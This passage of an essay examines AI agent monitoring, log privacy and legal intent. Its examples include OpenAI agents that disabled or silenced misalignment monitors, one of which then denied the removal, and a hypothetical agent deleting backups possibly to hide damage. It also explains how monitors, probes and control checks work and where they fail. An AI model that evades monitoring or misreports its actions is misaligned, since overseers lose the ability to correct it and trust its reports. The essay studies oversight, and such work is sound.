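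There is evidence for both explanations. Each agent had a real instruction to misapply, and in the Slack case the monitor had just stopped the work, so any agent in a hurry would have had a reason to keep the monitor from interfering. But both agents considered keeping the safeguards and then abandoned them, and both mistakes reduced monitoring. These two cases can't show whether such mistakes typically reduce monitoring, because OpenAI noticed them for doing so. An agent that misread an instruction and added too many alerts would probably not have been reported.

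Astra's denial that it removed the monitor also doesn't show whether it intended to escape monitoring. An agent with that intent would deny the removal, but an agent that had lost track of its changes or wanted its work to look complete might deny it too.

### How OpenAI plans to find out

Help Net Security lists three kinds of test that OpenAI plans: paired evaluations, resampling from the same point, and probes of the models' internal activity. Possible results, and what they would suggest, are:

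| Test | Would suggest over-literal obedience | Would suggest a tendency to avoid monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Paired evaluations | Agents drop a monitor about as often as any other component | Agents drop a monitor more often |
| Resampling from the same point | Removal mostly stops once the ambiguous instruction is clear | Removal continues, with a different justification |
| Probes of internal activity | Activity resembles that in ordinary misread instructions | Activity resembles that in known cases of evasion |

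In a paired evaluation, testers compare two tasks that differ in one respect. For example, Astra's copying job could include a misalignment monitor in one version and an ordinary performance logger in the other, with neither present in the reference code. If agents drop the monitor in 30 of 200 runs and the logger in 28, they are probably copying too literally. If the figures are 30 and 6, something about monitors makes agents drop them more often.

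The monitor and the logger also have to match in other respects. In the Slack case the monitor had blocked the job, and agents may remove monitors more often than loggers only because monitors block their work more often. The logger in the comparison should therefore block the job too. A tester could also tell half of the agents what the monitor is for. If this alone stops the removals, the agents probably hadn't understood why monitoring matters, which is one of the explanations OpenAI is considering.

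Resampling has the model continue the stored transcript many times from just before the agent changed its mind. If the model suppresses the alerts in 2 of 100 continuations, the October case was a rare slip, but if it does so in 80, the situation reliably produces the behaviour. To find out why, testers have to edit the transcript and resample again, for example by restoring the original rule against disabling the monitor, which the agent had loosened to "as appropriate". If suppressions fall from 80 to 5, the loose wording caused most of them. The testers would then have to go back a step and find out why the agent loosened the rule.

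Probes could help where the text doesn't show the agent's intent. A probe trained on known cases of evasion might give a high score at the moment the agent changed its mind, but it might also do so because the agent was thinking about monitoring, as any agent weighing these instructions would be. Testers would need examples of agents that considered a monitor and kept it, to check that the probe scores those lower. A low score would be hard to interpret, since the probe may never have learned to detect this kind of evasion.

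The results of all three tests could still be mixed. For example, the models might read instructions too literally in general, and do so somewhat more often when that disables a monitor. OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, the automatic check on all its internal coding work, to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. The block would apply whether an agent misread its instructions or wanted to escape. OpenAI also plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for each type of workload, and to shut down workloads that fall short.

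## What each method exposes about people

An agent's records also contain information about the people who use it, work beside it or appear in its files. Recording system events and inferring intent expose these people to different degrees. For example, the agent that silenced its monitor on 3 October was working through employees' feedback on Slack. OpenAI's reviewer gets the same context as the agent it checks, so it could read that feedback too.

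### A day with an office agent

Suppose the company also gives Ruiz an office agent, agent-12, which can use Ruiz's mail, calendar and files. Such products exist. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whichever apps the user connects. One Tuesday, agent-12's event log reads:

```
08:52 | agent-12 for M. Ruiz | calendar | moves 3 meetings from Thursday
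08:54 | agent-12 for M. Ruiz | mail     | opens 14 messages from T. Lindqvist
08:55 | agent-12 for M. Ruiz | files    | opens /hr/sick-leave-policy.pdf
23:10 | agent-12 for M. Ruiz | mail     | sends customers.xlsx to an outside address
```

The log contains no message text, yet a manager can learn from it that Ruiz cleared Thursday, looked up the sick leave policy and had work running late at night. A month of these entries would show Ruiz's working hours and closest colleagues. The manager could also guess wrongly, since Ruiz may have looked up the policy for somebody else.

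A monitor that reads the full conversation gets much more. It sees Ruiz's request: "Clear Thursday, I have a scan at the hospital and my manager doesn't know yet." It may also see this line in the agent's reasoning: "Ruiz may be seriously ill, so I should keep the reason vague." Ruiz never said that, so the file now contains the agent's guess about a named person's health.

| Person | What the event log shows | What the conversation and reasoning add |
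|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, who uses the agent | Working hours, tasks, files opened | The hospital scan, and the agent's guess about it |
| Lindqvist, a colleague | That she sent Ruiz at least 14 messages | What she wrote, including a complaint about their manager |
| A customer on the list | Only that a customer file went out | The customer's address and debts, if the agent opened the file |

The customer has probably never heard of agent-12, and real agents also handle the data of people who don't know about them. *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a Romanian report from Știrile ProTV that cites The Guardian, describes how OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in some of its training. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the images showed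 real people.

### How long to keep the records

Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to logs. Under data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in a form that identifies people for no longer than that purpose requires.

Investigators tend to want logs kept, because nobody knows beforehand which entry will matter. According to Știrile ProTV, OpenAI's staff were still finding previously unknown incidents in old logs in September 2026, and the company expected the review to take months. Australia's prime minister said that month that in June OpenAI's agents had entered a government portal containing medical data. If OpenAI deleted all its logs after 30 days, its staff would have had little left from June to examine.

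CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommends keeping ordinary application logs for between six months and a year in its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021). Each entry should record who created, viewed, changed or deleted personal data and when, and should refer to the data without copying it. The organisation should store the log apart from the main system and limit access to people who strictly need it.

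Some organisations can justify keeping logs for longer, usually up to three years, if they use them to catch insiders who misuse data. They should be able to show that such misuse would put people at risk, and should have written procedures for investigating it. A legal duty to keep logs, such as the one in the EU AI Act, or the need to analyse an intrusion afterwards can also justify a longer period. If the main system keeps its data for less than six months, CNIL prefers that the log contain no personal data from that system, or only pseudonyms. If neither is possible, software should automatically delete the data from the log when its retention period ends.

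CNIL wrote this non-binding advice for human users and doesn't discuss agents' transcripts. The advice against copying data is hard to reconcile with a transcript, though, because a transcript copies whatever the agent read. A company could keep its log entries for a year and its transcripts for 30 days. If it noticed the missing backups after three months, it could still establish that agent-07 deleted them and under which permission. But it would no longer have the sentence about "old copies", which was the best evidence of what the agent thought it was doing.

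Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the log's hash chain. To make sensitive text deletable, the company can store it elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, which remains valid after the text is deleted. A short text such as a name is easy to recover from its hash, because anyone can hash every name in the staff directory and look for a match. The company should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

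### When suspicion falls on the user

The last line of agent-12's log looks bad for Ruiz. Suppose Ruiz had written, "Have the customer figures ready for me at home", and the agent chose to send the whole customer list to Ruiz's private address. A monitor flags this as possible data theft, which is wrong because the agent was only trying to help. The company may then also mistake the agent's choice for Ruiz's. The log entry is accurate, but a security officer who reads it quickly will conclude that Ruiz sent the customer list home at night.

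Going from the agent's purpose to the user's is a separate inference. To take some invented numbers, suppose that in half of such alerts the agent really was trying to get data out of the company, and that in a fifth of those cases the user had asked it to. Then

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

and nine out of ten flagged users did nothing of the kind. The first number is generous, too, since most alerts about rare misconduct can be false. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for developers, warns that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy, or even that the agent departed from its instructions.

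In this case the sparse record is more dangerous to Ruiz than the full one, because the event log contains enough to accuse Ruiz but not the sentence from the conversation that would clear them. Data minimisation keeps other people from reading what an employee wrote, but it can also remove evidence the employee needs for their defence.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

To treat Ruiz fairly, the company would first have to tell Ruiz about the log. CNIL expects organisations to tell authorised users that a log exists, what it collects and how long they will keep it, for example on the login screen. Lindqvist never logs in to agent-12, so she wouldn't see a notice there. To reach her, the company would have to tell all its staff that a colleague's agent may read their messages and that a monitor may also read them.

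After an alert, Ruiz would need an explanation that lists the events behind it separately from the monitor's inferences, which it should also include. Ruiz can easily rebut a claim like "the agent sent the list at your request" by pointing to the actual request, but can't do this with the words "possible data theft".

An appeal needs a person who can read the original record and reverse the decision. The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days should keep a flagged one until the case is closed, so that the record is still available for an appeal.

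### OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers

OpenAI now runs a version of its misalignment monitoring for customers of its most capable models. The monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and looks for signs that the agent has misread its instructions in consequential work, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. NDTV Profit reports that this system, unlike OpenAI's internal one, doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the software allows, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

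After a pause, according to OpenAI's September help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the user opens the findings and compares them with what they wanted the agent to do. If the agent's actions were fine, the user can often let it continue. This process works well for false alarms because the person who knows the task decides within minutes.

When a customer has zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them, OpenAI can't explain an alert in detail and the user can't resume the chat. The alert's "reason" field may be empty. Customers whose data is best protected from OpenAI's staff therefore get the least detailed explanations. They can investigate with their own records, and they need to, because OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

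The arrangement also protects customers' privacy from OpenAI better than it protects employees' privacy from their employers. An alert includes identifiers the customer can use to find the affected work in its own systems. If agent-12 set off the monitor at 23:10, OpenAI's staff might never learn of it, but Ruiz's security department could read the conversation by the next morning.

A related system looks for deliberate misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across several interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, since the law requires OpenAI to report such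 material.)

A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content with OpenAI. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, notes that the company gave few details on how it would handle false positives. If OpenAI wrongly cut off a hospital, the hospital might have to appeal by handing over the records it chose zero retention to protect.

### What the remedies cost in oversight

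Recording metadata without content means keeping times, accounts, actions and file names but no text. This is roughly what CNIL recommends. It is enough for simple event alarms, but it loses any information a monitor could have found in the agent's reasoning.

Automated review still analyzes the content, but people don't routinely read it. The main drawback is that nobody at the developer checks whether the monitor was right. If the monitor stopped work at fifty companies because of the same misreading, each might see one odd alert, and OpenAI would learn of the pattern only if enough of them complained.

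Letting people read only flagged cases would reduce this exposure, and there may be few such cases. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs. Human reviewers could have read all of those alerts and still seen less than one run in 10,000, though the monitoring software had read nearly every run.

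Anthropic restricts access in this way. Since June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs for 30 days when businesses use its most capable models, including businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no employee can read this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access, so here an event log protects people from their overseers. However, a small group can examine only a limited number of cases, and an attack that no classifier flags may go unread for the full 30 days.

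Another remedy is to study usage only in aggregate. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups, a second model describes each remaining group, and a third checks the descriptions for private information. This method suits questions such as what people use an assistant for, but it is a poor way to find one agent with an unusual aim, because discarding small groups removes such cases.

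The privacy protection is also weaker than it first appeared. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers in a pilot in August 2026. The pilot's outside auditors reported that they couldn't reidentify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted on a local copy of the system. They argue that the audit didn't consider attackers with enough access, and that layers of filters can't replace a formal guarantee. Their attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more chats, and they didn't test it on the live service.

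### Does anyone have to read the content?

The argument for reading content is that some serious harm isn't visible any other way. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them might look like a fluke. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Metadata would show a large number of requests but not their purpose.

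Reading conversations can also reveal danger to a particular person. *ChatGPT, acuzat că raportează utilizatorii direct la poliție*, a 2025 Romanian report, covers OpenAI's statement that it may refer a ChatGPT conversation to the police if its human reviewers find an imminent threat. If somebody got hurt after such a conversation, it would be hard to defend a company that had stored it and never read it.

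Opponents reply that routine reading is surveillance, however good the purpose. The Romanian report quotes a blogger, Charles McGuinness, who recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures and thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was already passing sensitive content to the authorities. That suspicion lacks evidence, but a stronger objection is that the purpose can change once the data exists. CNIL warns that reusing security logs for another purpose may be misuse, and notes that police can obtain them in an investigation. Having software do the reading doesn't remove the problem either, because if Ruiz knows that a monitor will score every sentence, Ruiz may not tell agent-12 about the scan at all.

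The two sides can agree that checking one request at a time misses too much. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts it needs some context over time. The harder disagreement is over whether the AI company has to hold that context itself, where its own staff can read it.

Anthropic has partly met the objections to its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from businesses that couldn't use the models with sensitive data. The word "Drops" overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default retention period. Eligible customers can use zero retention for their internal applications until a new system lets them keep the monitoring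 data in a cloud they control.

Commercial pressure explains much of this, so it doesn't prove that the 30 days were unnecessary. If automated monitoring works as well on data that customers hold, routine access by the AI company's staff will be hard to justify, though reading flagged cases may still be justified. Neither company's announcement includes detection rates that would show whether the monitoring works as well.

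Private users have less say than businesses. OpenAI never offered zero retention on its consumer plans, and Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations before it changed the rules for businesses. If Ruiz had told a personal chatbot about the scan, no employer could have negotiated over who could read it.

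## Whether accountability needs a finding of intent

The customer whose backups are gone probably wants compensation and some assurance that the loss won't happen again. To get compensation, the customer has to establish who is responsible for what agent-07 did. The assurance also requires knowing why the agent did it.

Only people and organisations can pay or go to prison, so the law has to trace the agent's actions to them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on what this requires. For two thousand years, legal systems have treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Rajagopalan concludes that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient,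 and that enforcement is the harder problem. The "acting for" line in agent-07's log helps with enforcement, regardless of the agent's intent.

### What the EU will require companies to record

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people by their faces. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

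- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to follow how it performs after release
- helping the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from these fields who approved a wrongful match, but not why the system made it. The "intended purpose" that the Act often refers to is the use the provider intended, not a goal of the system.

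Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. National authorities can request access to the provider's logs. Six months would cover many investigations, but a lawsuit may begin after a company has deleted the logs.

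These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date many guides still give. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, they probably wouldn't cover Agent-07, because clearing disk space is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

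The Act's reporting duty doesn't depend on what the system was trying to do either. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The company's intent does matter when authorities set a fine, because the Act requires them to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

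### The American definition of a control incident

Three US agencies published guidance on 16 October 2026 that is closer to agent-07's case. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the country's civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

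The guidance defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A footnote adds that actions caused by prompt injection, or by a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model, count as instructed. Applied to the four explanations for the lost backups, the definition gives these results:

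| Why agent-07 deleted the backups | Did anyone direct it to? | Can it be a control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz or a standing rule named the folder | Yes, the operator | No |
| It took the folder for leftover copies | No | Yes |
| Planted text told it to | Yes, an adversary | No |
| It wanted the backups gone | No | Yes |

The log couldn't show whether the agent was mistaken or hostile, but the answer is the same in both cases. Staff would still have to decide whether the deletion was significant and whether it broke a limit. The permission system allowed it, but the company could argue that an implicit rule forbade deleting its only backups.

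Staff have to look beyond the damage to rule out that someone else instructed the agent, but they can often do this by checking records such as the task, the agent's setup and the files it read. The severity of an incident depends on factors such as the actions taken and their impact, and NIST, NSA and CISA don't list motive among those factors.

The guidance on stopping agents also relies on events. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. A person can confirm that a monitor has stopped without knowing whether an agent meant to stop it.

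Later practices do require some judgement about cause. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that voluntary reports to the government should focus on the unsanctioned actions "and the explanation for them". After an incident during training, the recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. To do this, a developer has to know roughly what the training rewarded. Correcting only the visible sign of a behaviour may hide the behaviour without stopping it, as OpenAI found when it penalised agents for writing about cheating. The guidance does not make an agent's motive a condition for calling something an incident, but a good explanation may well include the motive.

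In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that leaving out injected and backdoored actions creates a blind spot for the organisations that agents harm. The customer loses its backups whether or not planted text caused the deletion. The omission would be a serious defect in a rule about compensation, but it matters less in guidance on agents that exceed their instructions, since an attack through planted text can still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

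### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so these rules could leave people who use the programs free of liability. They propose judging the people behind the programs by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

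The law already holds people responsible in some cases without finding that they meant to cause harm. A driver who takes a bend too fast is negligent even if he thought it was safe. Courts also sometimes ascribe intent, for example by treating someone who knew that harm was substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Ayres and Balkin would extend both methods to AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Rules already stricter than negligence would stay as strict.

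The company might be liable for what agent-07 did on its behalf, and the developer for training it badly. A firm that hosted the agent for others might be liable for risks that a reasonable host would have known about. Replacing an employee with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to prove that the speaker understood the effect of the words, partly because fear of a wrongful conviction may deter people from lawful speech. A program has no such freedom to protect, so this reason for a subjective standard would not apply to AI agents even if they turned out to have intentions in some useful sense.

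A rough formula for negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, shows why a court might not need to know the agent's purpose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose that in any year the chance of losing the backups through a mistake is 0.002, through planted text 0.0005, and through a hostile agent 0.0001. If these possibilities don't overlap, the total probability of loss, P, is 0.0026. With a loss of $2 million, the expected loss is $5,200 a year. A rule in the storage system that blocks the deletion for any reason might cost $1,000 a year, so the company was negligent not to have one. If an expert then proves that the agent could not have been hostile, the expected loss falls to $5,000 and the company was still negligent. Courts rarely do the arithmetic this literally,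 but the cause matters to the calculation only if it changes the total or how well the precaution works.

An objective standard still requires someone to decide what was reasonable to expect. Developers may argue that they couldn't have foreseen the exact chain of events that led to a harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility when the chain was merely novel, complex or obscure. Plenty of people know that an agent with permission to delete backups might delete them, even if nobody foresaw the text in notes.txt. National Law Review expects the voluntary October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable design and use, in which case a company that ignored them might have to explain why.

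People outside the courtroom may mistakenly take ascribed intentions literally. To settle a question of liability, a judge might presume that agent-07 intended to destroy the backups, on the grounds that the loss was foreseeable. An engineer who took the judgment as a finding about the model might retrain it to remove hostility it never had.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a position between denying that machines have intentions and granting them legal personhood. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they think attributing intent and responsibility "can operate without status", so a court could find an agent's conduct intentional and still hold a human or a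 company liable.

### When a rule depends on intent

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that if nobody can explain or predict how a system reaches its decisions, its user may not have intended what it did, and a court can't examine the program's reasons as it would a person's. A rule that requires intent may then leave nobody liable. Bathaee thinks many tests of causation fail too, because they depend on what a person could foresee. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care faces the same difficulty, since it also depends on foreseeable risk.

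Bathaee proposes a sliding scale in which courts would keep the ordinary tests of intent when people supervise a system closely and can understand it, and relax them as the system becomes more autonomous or more opaque. He doesn't want strict liability (liability without fault) for all AI, partly because small developers could struggle to bear it. The scale seems sensible for agent-07, which acted alone but left readable records, though it gives a judge little help in deciding how far to relax the tests.

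Replacing intent with reasonableness works less well for offences where intent makes an otherwise ordinary act wrong. Traders cancel orders all the time, for example, and the law punishes them only if they planned the cancellation as part of a deception. A US Senate bill of December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for securities violations involving AI and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. But someone would still have to decide which cancelled orders were violations.

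Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) tries to keep such offences usable by defining intent in a way that people can test in a program. The definitions come from the common law:

- *Direct intent.* The outcome is what the program aims at.
- *Means-end intent.* The outcome is a step towards that aim.
- *Oblique intent.* The outcome is a side effect that the program expects with near certainty.
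- *Ulterior intent.* The program does one thing in order to do another later.

Ashton wants these definitions because, without some definition of intent, a developer who gives a learning program a broad objective can't forbid it to commit an offence of intent or find out whether it has committed one. He leaves aside whether an algorithm can deserve blame.

The verdict can depend on how intent is defined. An agent that knowingly deletes good backups to free space doesn't intend their loss under Ward's definition, but under Ashton's it has oblique intent to destroy them. Two experts could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree in court about whether it intended the loss, until a judge told them which definition to use.

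### How a jury found intent in a trading program

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, to place orders far faster than a person could. In 2015 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud and of spoofing, which American law defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A federal appeals court upheld the convictions and his three-year prison sentence. Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes the evidence.

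In one round of trading in copper futures, Coscia's programs placed a small order to sell at 32755, above the market price. They then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These made demand look strong, and the small order was filled at 32755. The programs then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, the small order was filled, and the programs cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks, the programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

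The defence argued that these were real orders which anyone could have accepted, and that cancelling orders is commonplace. For a single order, that is a good argument. The prosecution answered it with figures from another exchange, Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia had used the same programs:

| Orders on Intercontinental Exchange, August to October 2011 | Large orders | Small orders |
|---|---|---|
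| Placed | 24,814 | 6,782 |
| Share that led to trades | 0.5% | About 52% |
| Approximate number that led to trades | 124 | 3,527 |

The small orders were about a hundred times more likely to go through. The exchange's compliance director testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. He also compared the average size of the orders that Coscia showed to the market with the average size of those filled. The ratio was about 1,600% for Coscia, and between 91% and 264% for other traders. (The charges covered only his trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but the jury heard about both.)

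These figures show that the large orders hardly ever traded. They don't quite show that Coscia intended this, since a badly designed program might also cancel its large orders too early. Evidence of his intent came from the programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump [the] market". Park designed the large orders to avoid being filled. The program cancelled them after a delay, usually of milliseconds, or when part of a large order traded or the small orders had traded completely.

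The rule about partial trades seems especially revealing. A trader who wanted to sell 50 contracts would normally be pleased to have sold ten, but this program withdrew the order after a partial sale. When investigators asked Coscia in a deposition why the small orders had no similar limits, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial, he explained that there was "less risk there", which is a possible motive for limiting large orders.

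Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that, during oral argument, Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intent. The order records established the pattern, and the testimony connected it to what Coscia had asked for.

### If the program had devised the strategy itself

Suppose Coscia had given a learning program trading data and an instruction to make money, and it had discovered the same strategy on its own. The exchange would have the same records, with the same gap between 0.5% and 52%. But Park could not testify about a decoy, because nobody would have asked for one. The cancellation rules might exist only as patterns among millions of numbers inside the program, and Coscia could truthfully say he didn't know why the program cancelled the large orders.

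An investigator could still apply Ward's test in a simulated market. If the program stopped placing large orders once the small order was sure to trade at the target price, it had probably used the large orders to move the price. A pattern of cancelling them would suggest ulterior intent in Ashton's sense. If the program was a language model, its written reasoning might even contain the word "decoy". But all of this would be evidence about the program rather than about Coscia, who would be the defendant.

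To show his intent, prosecutors would need evidence that he learned what the program was doing and let it continue. Suppose the exchange emailed him the fill rates in the third week, and his system's log shows that he opened the email and left the program running. From then on, he could not easily claim ignorance of the cancellations. An event log can be strong evidence of a *person's* intent because it may show what they knew and what they did next.

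A rule that requires human intent also gives traders a reason not to check their programs' fill rates. A trader who never checks is safer under it than one who checks and hesitates. Objective standards remove that advantage, because a reasonable trader running such a program would check how often its orders trade. This is probably the best practical argument for Ayres and Balkin's approach, though it supports civil liability more easily than prison. Imprisoning someone for a strategy they neither chose nor knew about would be harsh, even if they should have checked.

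### Which decisions about agent-07 can proceed without a motive

The company can stop agent-07 as soon as it sees the deletion. If the agent made an innocent mistake, the company loses some hours of work, whereas a hostile agent left running for those hours could do more damage. The company can also tell the customer that the backups are gone, under which account and at what time, and correct the explanation later. A victim can change passwords and look for missing data long before anyone has settled the agent's motive. OpenAI told Australia about the agents in the country's government portal 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar.

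Compensation can usually be based on events too, along with evidence of which precautions were reasonable. The exceptions depend on the state of mind of a person or company. For example, American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement. A finding that agent-07 was hostile wouldn't show that the company infringed wilfully, but evidence that its managers had read and ignored a warning about the agent might.

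Retraining is different, because the developer has to choose what to change. If the agent confused backups with leftover files, it needs practice in checking what a file is for. If it was trying to hide damage to the database, that practice might only make it better at finding the backups.

Predicting whether the loss will happen again also depends on why the agent deleted the backups. Suppose the company runs the agent on 200 servers, and 12 of them keep backups in vaguely named folders. If the names caused the mistake, renaming 12 folders removes most of the danger. If the agent was hiding evidence of what it had done, all 200 servers are still at risk. A ban on deleting backups would protect the backups in both cases, but it wouldn't protect the logs or other evidence that a hostile agent might target next.

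Rerunning that night's events once won't settle the matter, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May identified this problem. They recommended, among other things, recording activity at the level of the system's reasoning, which ordinary security tools may miss.

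Punishing a person requires judging that person's state of mind, and the agent's purpose is at most indirect evidence of it. If the log shows that Ruiz asked the agent only to free up space, the agent's hostile intent doesn't make Ruiz guilty of destroying the backups. If Ruiz had instead written "make sure nobody can restore the orders table", it would be no defence that the agent believed it was doing routine maintenance.
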